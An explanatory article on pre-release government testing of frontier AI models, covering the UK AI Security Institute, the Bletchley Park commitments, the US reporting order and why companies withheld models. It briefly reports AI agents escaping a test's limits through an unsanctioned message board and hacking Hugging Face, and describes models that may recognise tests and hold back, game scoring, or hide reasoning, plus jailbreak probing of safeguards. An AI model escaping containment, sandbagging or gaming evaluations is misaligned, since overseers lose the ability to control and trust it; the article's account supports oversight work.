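# Testing frontier AI models before release: the UK institute, voluntary access and the case for compulsion

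## What testing before release means

Pre-release testing means checking an AI model's dangerous abilities, and the protections around them, before customers or the public can use it. It concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose systems that are among the most capable of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers test these models themselves. Since 2023 governments have asked to do some of the testing too, and several leading companies agreed to this in principle at a summit at Bletchley Park that November. Britain founded the first state body to do this testing, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI has never had the legal power to demand access to a model, and by the end of 2026 British politicians were arguing over whether anyone should have that power.

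Testers examine what a model can do, including whether it can help a person make a pathogen or break into a computer network, and whether it can act on its own in ways its developer never intended. They also test how well its safeguards work, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that should stop it from giving dangerous help. A model can have strong or weak safeguards whatever its capabilities. For example, it may know a great deal about anthrax but reliably refuse to share it.

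### From the end of training to public release

A frontier model begins as a base model, produced by a long first phase of training on very large quantities of text and other data. The base model continues whatever text it receives, with few limits on what it will produce. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, work through problems and decline certain requests. Engineers save and compare many versions along the way, then add filters to screen the chosen version's inputs and outputs. By this time the developer's own staff are often using the model to write code or run experiments.

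Harm can start before release. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Testing shortly before launch would come too late to prevent such an accident. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, raised the incident in a September letter to the minister for AI (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026) and asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

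Outside testers generally arrive once the developer has a version close to the one it means to sell. They usually have days or weeks, and no common standard sets the length. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes access as fragmented, with each company settling terms ad hoc for each kind of outsider. In the time they have, testers must connect the model to their own tools, run their tests, report what they find and check the repair of any hole. They also have to do the slow work of elicitation, which means using tools, varied prompts and repeated attempts to draw out the most the model can do, so that the test does not understate it.

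Testing an early version gives testers more time, but the results may not apply to the released model, because later training can add abilities or change what the model refuses. Testing the final version removes that doubt but leaves much less time, since the company has usually chosen its launch date. A short window weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. Testers who get a working attack from a model in two days have shown that it can produce one, but failing to get one in that time is only weak evidence that it can't.

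Developers often release a model in stages. OpenAI set the precedent in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that it published in successive versions so that people could study each one before the next came out. In 2026 Anthropic first opened its Mythos model to a limited group, including defenders who used it to find and fix flaws in their own systems, and later widened the group. General release follows, usually with a system card, in which the developer reports its tests and safeguards.

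The AI Security Institute tests models both before and after release. If a model runs on the developer's own servers, finding a problem after release is still useful because the developer can add a filter or withdraw the model. It is much less useful for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Copies stay in circulation whatever the developer later decides, so only a test before release can prevent a flawed model from spreading.

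Testing before release has limits, even when there is plenty of time for it. RUSI points out that the companies themselves describe many of their tests as benign proxies for the dangerous task, sensitive to noise and to the software around the model. Neither a high nor a low score on such a proxy is enough to establish how much the model would help an attacker in a real operation.

### What a tester can see

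How much a tester learns depends as much on the kind of access as on the time allowed. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) surveyed six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and found wide differences in the access each would give outsiders.

The shallowest kind of testing is ordinary use through a chat window or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. The tester sends prompts, thousands if necessary, and collects the answers to learn how the model will behave for customers with its safeguards in place. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a report from inside AISI, describes four experts trying to get a chatbot to list the ingredients for making anthrax. When it declined, they turned to a custom algorithm. They were testing the chatbot's safeguards by looking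 for a jailbreak, a trick that gets past them.

Ordinary access is a poor way to measure capability, because a refusal looks the same whether or not the model could have answered. Harrington and Vermeulen found that most developers did not disclose enough about changes to their models and filters for researchers to reproduce a result. Some people who probed the models also risked losing their accounts, because probing can look like the misuse that the terms of service forbid.

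To keep refusals from obstructing tests, a developer can supply a version of the model with its filters off and little or no training to decline requests. The tester can then measure directly what a successful attacker would obtain. Comparing this version with the public one gives an estimate of how much protection the safeguards provide, which is important if the company's case for release rests on them. Fine-tuning, a short course of extra training on chosen examples, serves a similar purpose. It can often remove refusals or bring out a skill that prompting alone did not reach. In 2024 many developers sold fine-tuning through their APIs, according to Harrington and Vermeulen, but researchers often could not get base models or examine the filters separately.

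Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers commonly hide this text from customers or show only a summary. A tester who can read the reasoning has a better chance of explaining a result. A model may have failed a task because it lacked the knowledge, or because it recognised the task as a test and held back. It may have passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The final answer alone is often not enough to distinguish these cases. The reasoning is not conclusive evidence either, because a model can omit something that shaped its answer.

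The deepest access is to the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training. A tester who has them can run the model on separate machines, retrain it and record its internal activity. The tester can then look for things that do not appear in the model's output, such as a sign that it has recognised a test, and suppress that sign to see whether the behaviour changes. These methods are still immature. The parameters are also a company's most valuable secret, and anyone who steals a copy has the model permanently, so developers of closed models have strong reasons to keep them on their own systems. With an open-weight model, everyone gets this access on the day of release.

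Some useful evidence lies outside the model, in its training data, records of how people use it and the developer's own test results. Harrington and Vermeulen found that the leading developers shared neither training data nor information about usage trends. They also described the developers as gatekeepers who can favour research that fits their own priorities or threatens their business less.

A promise of "access" means very little unless it specifies the kind of access. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators but, as RUSI observes, does not define it. A company could meet that wording by giving evaluators an ordinary user account for a few days.

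### Four meanings of mandatory testing

People who call for mandatory testing may mean any of four legal arrangements, and a law can include one without the others.

The mildest requirement is that developers test their own models for certain dangers before release and keep evidence that they did so. The EU's AI Act imposes this type of duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers are well placed to do this because they know their models best, already have every kind of access and can begin during training. But they also choose the tests, judge the results and lose money if a launch is delayed.

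Requiring developers to let outsiders test their models addresses that conflict of interest. The outsider may be a private auditor or a public body. An access power is a public body's right to demand a model, or information about it, from the developer. The main difficulty is drafting the law, which has to specify how deep the access goes and how long before release it begins. A law that grants only a right to "test the model" could leave an institute with no more access than a paying customer.

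Testing rules can also include a duty to publish results. Without one, outsiders can test a model thoroughly while the public learns nothing of it. In June 2026 US Senator Ted Budd complained of something similar at CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Publication lets other researchers check the work and lets customers compare models. But full details of a biological or cyber test might also teach an attacker how to cause harm, so a workable duty would probably separate a confidential report to government from a public summary.

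The strongest arrangement gives officials the power to delay or block release. Without that power, a public tester who finds a serious danger can only advise, and the company may disagree and launch anyway. But officials need some standard for deciding when a model is too dangerous, and they will sometimes hold back a useful product by mistake. The power to stop a model can also exist without a duty to test it. In June 2026, for example, the US commerce secretary used export controls to cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models, one of which had been on sale for three days.

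Most of this scheme appears, arranged differently, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee that lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The lack of safety evidence before release corresponds to the duty to test, the lack of statutory powers for model access and of independent verification to the duty to let outsiders in, and the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment to the power to block. The list omits publication of test results. It does include the lack of any definition of acceptable risk, without which a blocking power would have no fixed trigger, and weak control over internal use, which a rule covering only release would miss.

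The committee also notes that American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. A British power to block releases could keep a model off the British market, but it could hardly stop the model from being developed abroad or, if it is open-weight, stop people in Britain from downloading it.

### AISI and CAISI

The British government founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced its present name, the AI Security Institute, on 14 February 2025. Kyle (2025) explained in a letter ten days later that "Security" better reflected its focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind,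 and writes its own testing software, Inspect, which it gives away. Its budget was £66 million in the financial year 2025/26, and DSIT (2025) planned £60 million a year from then until 2029/30. In July 2026 the prime minister broke up DSIT, and the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) put AISI under the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government.

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. Its budget is much smaller than the UK institute's. A NIST budget presentation gives $11.0 million, with a planned increase to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027. According to NIST's *Center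 for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, and assessing the models of foreign adversaries. It also has the task, unusual for a testing body, of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. The longer name in that title was in use by November 2026, after the federal government had replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the change more aspirational than accurate. The body was called CAISI during most of the events of 2025 and 2026.

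AISI is not a regulator. It works by consent, and British law provides none of the four arrangements to support it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes an institute that relies on companies' goodwill, which only legislation could change. Its lack of legal power may have helped it gain access to models. According to RUSI, developers are reluctant to give access to the EU's AI Office, which has a legal right to ask, precisely because it is a regulator. Companies have less to fear from showing an unfinished model to a body that cannot fine them, though they can also refuse it with less risk.

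## What was agreed at Bletchley Park in 2023

Three leading laboratories promised Britain access to their models five months before AISI was set up. The companies and governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 endorsed a longer text about testing, but it did not settle most of the practical questions.

### Promises before the summit

On 12 June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. He did not set out the terms of this access. "Early" suggests access before release, but "priority" could mean only preferential access to a model already on sale. Sunak said the access would help build better evaluations and improve understanding of the technology's opportunities and risks. He did not say that anyone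 would check a particular model before its launch. A week later The Next Web, in *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023), noted that it was still unclear what type of data the companies had pledged to share.

In the same speech, Sunak committed £100 million to an expert taskforce, soon known as the Frontier AI Taskforce and chaired by Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. The UK Government said on its summit website that the taskforce was building a research team that could evaluate risk at the frontier of AI. AISI grew out of this team in November. Sunak also said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, though no regulation supported the access he had just announced.

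The following month, on 21 July 2023, the Biden administration obtained a broader set of promises from seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the eight voluntary commitments they accepted. The first was to red-team every major public release within the commitments' scope, which means attacking or misusing a system on purpose to find its faults. The companies promised to use both their own staff and outsiders, including independent experts. They would pay particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, models' capacity to use tools, control physical equipment and copy themselves, and societal harms such as discrimination. They also promised to publish reports on the models, including the safety evaluations they had conducted.

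According to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, this was the first time all seven companies had committed to let outside experts test their systems before release. But each company could choose its own experts, and none promised to let a government test its systems. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that the commitments did not settle who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

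Where the commitments mentioned particular models, they also applied only to those more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and anything else then on the market. A company could therefore release a new model about as capable as GPT-4 without any outside test and still meet its commitments. Microsoft (2023) promised that before releasing any highly capable models it might train itself in future, it would have one or more independent experts test them. For the OpenAI models it was already selling through its cloud service, it said it would refer customers to whatever results OpenAI made available.

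White House officials called the commitments a "bridge to regulation", and the companies intended them to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

### The declaration and the testing statement

The summit produced two main texts on consecutive days, and only the second brought companies into an arrangement for testing.

On 1 November, 28 countries and the European Union agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK Government published. The countries included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Nigeria, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. *At UK's AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing* reports that some lawmakers in Sunak's own party had criticised him for inviting China. He replied that any effort on AI safety had to include the leading players.

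The states declared that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic harm through deliberate misuse or loss of control. They said developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. They encouraged developers to be open about their plans for measuring and limiting dangerous capabilities. The states themselves resolved to work on evaluation metrics, testing tools and public-sector expertise. No company was party to the declaration, and it did not commit any state to testing companies' models.

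The second text, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is a statement by the summit's British chair dated 2 November. Its list of participants is much shorter. The governments are Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, along with the European Union. The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Google and its subsidiary Google DeepMind, Amazon Web Services, Inflection AI, xAI and Mistral AI. China did not take part. Information Age, in *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways*, called the result a legally non-binding deal under which companies had agreed to let the British government test their latest models.

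The statement is more cautious than that. Its participants "recognised the importance of bringing together governments" and developers to collaborate on testing the next generation of models. They shared an "ambition" to put the session's outcomes into practice, and the governments "plan" to invest in testing and to share results. The statement contains no commitment by any company to hand over a model.

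The participants made developers responsible for devising and conducting safety tests. Governments accepted an increasing role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", which a government could do by arranging for a private evaluator to test the models. This role covers only models "developed within their countries". In 2023 that meant the United States for most of the companies on the list, while Britain had a clear role mainly for the models of Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Governments kept their existing responsibilities where a model is only on sale, so that they could still protect their citizens. That left their legal powers intact, but Britain had none over access to models. If another government tested a model, Britain could hope to see the results, since governments planned to share them with countries where the model would be deployed when they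 could do so safely.

The participants described the risks in three broad groups: national security, the safety of the population, and significant harm to society. They did not specify pathogens, hacking or self-replication, which the seven companies had specified for the White House in July. They were firmest about timing, saying that tests "should be conducted before and after" deployment. A government that saw a model only after customers had it would therefore get less than the participants had endorsed.

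The statement sets no minimum period for testing, so "before" could still mean two months or an afternoon. It does not specify whether testers would get a version without safeguards, read a model's reasoning or examine its parameters. It gives no criteria for deciding which models belong to the "next generation". No participant agreed to delay a release, fix a fault or even respond to the testers' findings if a model tested badly, and nobody defined what would count as a failure. The statement's only milestone applies to AISI, which was to build its evaluation process in time for the next models, including those due for release in 2024.

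On the same day the government described the outcome in stronger terms. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) said countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. The companies also agreed to "support" independent evaluation of their next models, and Britain welcomed commitments from those attending to work with AISI "to allow for pre-deployment testing". Sunak called the agreement a landmark in his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and welcomed the companies' willingness to deepen the "privileged access" Britain already had. He said in the UK Government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), that companies should no longer be left to "mark their own homework".

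The companies may have promised more at the meeting than the chair's statement records, or the hosts may have made a modest text sound stronger than it was. Company leaders' remarks in the press release suggest the second is more likely. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was excited to see AISI launched, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic looked forward to "partnering closely" with it, but neither mentioned giving it an unreleased model. Whether the companies had promised such access became important within months, when British officials expected models that some companies did not provide.

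According to the chair's summary, several participants suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory footing. One proposal was that, in certain circumstances, governments should presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe, which would create "gates" for it to pass before deployment. Another was for governments to test models early in training. The participants left all of this to later summits. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said in the press release that voluntary commitments were good but would "not be meaningful without more accountability".

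### What the companies said about outside testing

Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, had asked the leading developers to set out their safety policies, and the government published their answers on 27 October, a few days before the summit. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the nine areas it asked about, including evaluations and red-teaming, sharing information with government, and the security of model parameters. It also lists seven companies that answered: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The government published its own catalogue of good practices alongside their answers. A note to its press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, states that these practices were not policy that anyone had to enact.

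In its answer, OpenAI reported that external red-teamers had tested GPT-4 before its public release. They checked whether the model could help with nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons, increase cyber risk, or replicate itself, and whether its use of tools created dangers.

Anthropic had used several outside groups to test its models. Its *Red teaming and model evaluations* named the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that checked whether models could gather resources, copy themselves and resist being shut down, and a Stanford University project that compares models on standard tests. Anthropic had also hired an unnamed third party to look for misuse relevant to national security. It wanted democratic governments to play a larger part in testing and had lobbied for more money for NIST.

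Google DeepMind (2023) wrote that it worked with external evaluators and red-teamers and was giving outsiders "structured access" to one of its leading models. It was also working with the Frontier AI Taskforce on access for selected researchers. The company warned against relying on evaluations as a failsafe, partly because nobody had established standard methods or a legitimate way to decide what score was safe enough.

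Microsoft (2023) described a Deployment Safety Board, run jointly with OpenAI, that reviewed frontier models before release. The review involved a second company, but that company had a large commercial interest in the launch. Microsoft also supported licensing for frontier models, a much stronger measure than anything the governments agreed at Bletchley.

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, a group of 15 researchers, compared six of the policies (all but Inflection's) with the government's 42 practices in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*. They gave two points for each practice a company clearly met and one for each it might have met. Anthropic scored 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. They found that Amazon made no commitment to third-party audits. Meta lost points mainly over protecting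 model parameters and preventing misuse, both difficult for a company that lets people download its models. None of the six did particularly well on sharing information with government authorities. The scores came from a rapid reading of what companies had written, so they measure stated policy and cannot show how a company would treat a government tester.

MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), from a Californian research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, judged most of the nine areas in the request reasonable but criticised it for leaving out independent risk assessments. Companies could have given good answers in every area and still been left to judge the overall danger of their own models.

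### The American reporting order

On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened, US President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start making reports compulsory for developers of the most powerful models. The order drew on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

Under the White House order, a developer had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. These figures applied until the commerce secretary set others. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would take between eleven and twelve days to reach the main threshold.

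A computing threshold lets a developer work out whether a planned model will cross it. The duty covered planned training as well as finished models, so officials could learn of a model before it was built. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. The order's underlying category, the "dual-use foundation model", depended on what a model could do. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, reproduced the definition, which covers broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A developer with a more efficient training method could build such a model and stay below the threshold.

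Companies above the threshold had to tell the government about their training and how they protected it, who held the model's parameters, and how the model had performed in red-team tests. NIST was to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to report results only if they had done red-teaming on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, or self-replication.

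The order therefore let the government demand information, but not examine a model or delay its release. It still went further than the Bletchley statement in one respect, because it legally required companies above the threshold to share their test results with the government.

The 90 days ran out in late January 2024. On 29 January, Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that the administration was about to start implementing the requirement. The companies had committed to certain categories of test, but they did not yet have to follow a common standard. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted to know systems were safe before release and that companies "need to meet that bar". The order required companies to report but did not set a safety bar for them to meet. Boak's article does not describe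 the contents of any company's report, so it does not show what officials learned.

President Trump rescinded Biden's order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). The reporting duty had lasted just under a year. The new administration explained in its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) that the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The repeal did not release the seven companies from their promises of July 2023, which they had said would stand until regulation replaced them.

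## Why companies held models back in 2023 and 2024

By April 2024, more than five months after the Bletchley summit, reporters could find only one large developer that had let AISI test a model before release. The others gave reasons, some openly and some through unnamed sources. AISI could resolve several of these concerns by improving its procedures, and later did. The most serious was the competitive disadvantage of waiting while a rival launches, which neither AISI nor any single company could remove.

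### What reporters found

In February, the Financial Times reported that companies wanted to know how long AISI's tests would take and what would happen if the tests found a fault. According to *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024), sources close to the companies urged AISI to work faster and pointed out that no law obliged the companies to change or delay a product because of AISI's findings. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, replied on LinkedIn that "companies agreed that governments should test their models before they are released". A government spokesperson said that testing was under way and that companies should act on any risks before launch.

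According to the Indian news site LatestLY (2024), Google DeepMind responded that the British government had access to its models for research and safety, and to build expertise over the long term. This resembles Sunak's announcement of June 2023, and neither makes clear whether the access came before release. OpenAI and Meta declined to comment.

Politico published a fuller account on 19 April, which the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) summarises. Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed testing before release, of its Gemini model, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had yet to give access to unreleased models.

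*AI Safety Newsletter #34*, from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, reports the companies' replies. Anthropic had launched Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without giving AISI time to test it. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said, "Pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but ..." A Meta spokesperson argued that, as an American company, Meta should have to comply only with American regulations. The newsletter quotes nothing from OpenAI. Unnamed sources at the laboratories said testing could leak trade secrets and slow releases.

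The evidence is strongest against Anthropic, because it had put a named model on sale without a test by AISI and a co-founder defended the omission. Meta released the parameters of Llama 3 at about the same time, which no later test could undo. The case against OpenAI is harder to judge, since "yet to give access" could also describe a company with nothing new to submit. The reports covered only four of the nine companies in the Bletchley testing session (counting Google and DeepMind as one) and did not cover Microsoft, Amazon or the rest.

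AISI's own reporting fits Politico's account. In May, Hogarth wrote in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that AISI had tested one frontier model before deployment, but he did not name the model. He also wrote of "real engagement" from the leading companies and promised to share more later.

### The committee asks for names

The science committee published its report on 28 May 2024, shortly before a general election. It qualified its concern about the press reports with "if true", but said that AISI's mission and its ability to build public trust would be undermined if it could not get unreleased models. It also said that a refusal would contravene the "reported agreement" at Bletchley. That fits the British hosts' description of the agreement better than it fits the testing statement, in which no company had promised to hand over a model.

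The committee asked the government to confirm which models AISI had tested before release, how it had tested them and what it had found. It also asked whether developers had made changes as a result, and whether any had declined to. For models that AISI could not get, the committee wanted the developer's name and its justification. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, repeated the demand for names in the press release, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*.

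Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, had already avoided telling the Commons on 17 April which models AISI would test before release. When Computer Weekly published *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*, her department had not answered the magazine's question about whether AISI had tested every model the companies had agreed to provide. The new Labour government responded to the committee in January 2025. *Governance of AI*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, records that officials were still working on access agreements with developers and that ministers promised to give AISI a basis in law. A year later an MP asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. The minister replied in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), that the government gives no "running commentary" on such tests.

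Access did improve during 2024. Hersey (2024) reported in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute* that Anthropic gave AISI its next model before launching it in June, and understood that only Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done so by then. In November, officials said AISI had tested 16 models in its first year, including one from OpenAI, according to Hersey (2024) in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*. That count includes models already on sale, so it doesn't show how many AISI tested before release. Still, Anthropic gave early access within about two months of Clark's remark in April, so what had been "very difficult" was not impossible.

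### How good the reasons were

The strongest objection was that testing would delay releases. Unnamed sources at the laboratories raised it, and the government conceded part of the point. Replying to a House of Lords committee that had called reliance on voluntary commitments naïve, Donelan (2024) wrote of "intense competition between companies to release ever-more-capable systems". She saw this as a reason to watch closely whether companies complied, but the same competition also meant that a company stood to lose ground by waiting.

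How long a company would wait depended on the test results. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute's review of its first year, describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and a report. If they show something worrying, testers spend another week or two on manual work, such as devising new attacks. If they show a large jump in capability, experts probe the model at length and sometimes run experiments that compare people working with and without it, which can take several more weeks. The most alarming models therefore take the longest to test, and a company cannot know when it agrees to testing whether its model will be one of them.

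Even the shorter tiers look long compared with the time some companies later gave their own testers. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI had given testers six months with GPT-4 but had since cut the time for new models to days. A company can reduce the delay by bringing AISI in while its own staff are still working on the model. Outside testing then adds little to the schedule, and the objection is mainly to late access.

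The companies' questions about method were reasonable in early February 2024. Within days of the Financial Times story, the AI Safety Institute (AISI) published its approach to evaluations, including the kinds of test it was developing and the risks it would measure. AISI had good reason to withhold the details, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to answer them. It later said it was looking for a level of disclosure that would let companies trust its results without seeing its full methods. Some uncertainty therefore had to remain, but companies wanted more guidance than they had. Elliot Jones of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told the Lawfare podcast that companies and academics would love regulators to specify which evaluations they needed.

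The companies had a better case when they asked what would follow a bad result. The government expected them to take "any relevant action" before launch, but nobody had agreed what was relevant or how serious a fault had to be. AISI would not certify a model as safe or take responsibility for a decision to release it, so a company could learn of a fault days before launch and have to decide alone what to do, and take all the blame. AISI has since acknowledged the need for shared thresholds and for agreement on what a developer should do once a model crosses one. But the companies could have pressed for such terms as a condition of access, so this problem alone hardly explains why they gave none.

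Jack Clark did not explain why testing was so difficult, but part of the reason is probably that a model keeps changing until shortly before launch. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) warns of a "bait-and-switch", in which testers approve a model that differs from the one in the product. AISI has considered doing most of its work on an earlier "proxy" model that is similar enough to the final one, but it regards what counts as "similar enough" as an open scientific question. This difficulty is a reason to let testers examine the early version and then briefly check the final one, which is more access than most companies were offering.

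Unnamed sources raised the fear of leaks, speaking of intellectual property in general. The risk to a model's parameters, the most valuable secret, was small at the time. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, evaluators usually just sent prompts through an API, which leaves the parameters on the company's servers. But an unreleased model's abilities and launch date would also be useful to a competitor, and AISI had hired people from leading developers. AISI required them to declare conflicts of interest, limited information to named groups of staff, used code names for companies and tests, and regularly had its systems attacked to find weaknesses. These measures make a leak less likely but cannot rule one out. The concern also grows as tests get better, because AISI wants a version of the model with safeguards removed, the ability to fine-tune it, and regular talks with the engineers who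 know it best.

The Bletchley statement gave some support to Meta's preference for testing by its home government, because it gave governments a role in external testing of models "developed within their countries". The Center for AI Safety objected that the United States had agreed to work with Britain on testing. But that agreement was between the two institutes and did not oblige American companies to give Britain anything. Meta's argument was weaker in practice in the spring of 2024, because the American institute was only starting up. OpenAI and Anthropic signed access agreements with it later that year (Communications of the ACM, *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*). The question of which government should test a model returned in September 2026, when Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid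 rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes British fears that Washington would become the only reviewer.

A related worry was that many governments would each want their own test. By May 2024 Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore had safety institutes, and the EU's AI Office was preparing to evaluate models. The companies did not mention this worry in their reported replies, but AISI was plainly aware of it, since Hogarth hoped a network of institutes would make it easier for companies to deal with several countries. In 2024 the worry was mostly about the future. Anthropic's June test also suggested a remedy, because the American institute received the British institute's results.

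In their reported replies, the companies didn't mention legal exposure either, though their lawyers might have had reason to raise it. If a government tester reports a fault and the company launches anyway, the report could later help a claimant prove that the company knew. The British government found early on that existing law often made it hard to hold developers to account, so this risk was slight in Britain. A California bill under discussion that spring would have exposed developers to lawsuits if they broke its rules on testing. Lawyers may have worried privately, but nobody has shown that this led a company to withhold a model from AISI.

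### An invented example of the incentives

A simple game with invented figures shows why companies find it so hard to deal with the cost of delay on their own. Two rival firms each have a model ready to launch and must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to let an institute test it for three weeks. Testing finds flaws early, which saves a firm £40m in later repairs. Waiting costs it £30m a week if the rival launches at once and takes its customers, but £10m a week if the rival also waits. A firm that skips the test while its rival takes it gains £60m.

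One firm's result, in millions of pounds, depends on both decisions:

| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm tests** | 40 − (3 × 10) = 10 | 40 − (3 × 30) = −50 |
| **Firm skips** | 60 | 0 |

If the rival skips testing, the firm does better to skip it too, because making nothing is better than losing £50m. If the rival tests, the firm still does better to skip, because it makes £60m instead of £10m. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both skip and make nothing, although each would have made £10m if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even when neither firm is careless about safety, and an unenforceable promise to test would not change the payoffs.

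A rule that binds both firms changes their incentives. Skipping testing earns a firm £50m more than testing, whatever its rival does, so a fine of more than £50m makes testing the better choice if the firm is certain to be fined for skipping. If it thinks it has an even chance of escaping the fine, the fine has to exceed £100m. When both firms test, each makes £10m, so a company that would never volunteer alone could sensibly support a law that also binds its competitor.

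Such a rule has to apply to both firms in the markets that matter to them. Suppose only one country requires the test, sales there are worth £20m to a firm, and complying costs it £30m, net of anything it gains from the results. The firm saves £10m by withholding the model from that country and launching everywhere else. The country gets neither the product nor the test, and people abroad use an untested model. If a second country of the same size accepts the same test, the two markets are worth £40m and the firm complies. If the second country requires a separate test costing another £30m, the firm would have to pay £60m for £40m of sales, so it stays out of both.

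The length of the delay matters as much as the law. Suppose the institute could start early enough to add only one week to the schedule and still find the same flaws. If its rival skipped testing, a firm would then make £10m by testing and nothing by skipping. But if its rival tested, the firm would still prefer to skip, because it would make £60m rather than £30m. Faster testing therefore helps but doesn't remove the incentive to skip.

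### Where real companies differ

The example leaves out the public, whose possible losses are the reason governments want the tests. It also treats the launch as a single event, but developers face the same choice at every launch. Suppose each firm tests until the other skips a test, then never tests again. A firm that skips gains £60m once and nothing afterwards, while firms that keep testing each gain £10m per launch. If each launch counts for a fraction *d* of the one before it, the repeated £10m is worth £10m/(1 − *d*), which reaches £60m when *d* is five-sixths. Firms that care that much about the future can keep testing without a law. But each has to know whether the other tested, which is difficult because the government refuses to say which models AISI has seen. Releasing the names the committee asked for would have helped, and Anthropic did help by announcing its own test in June.

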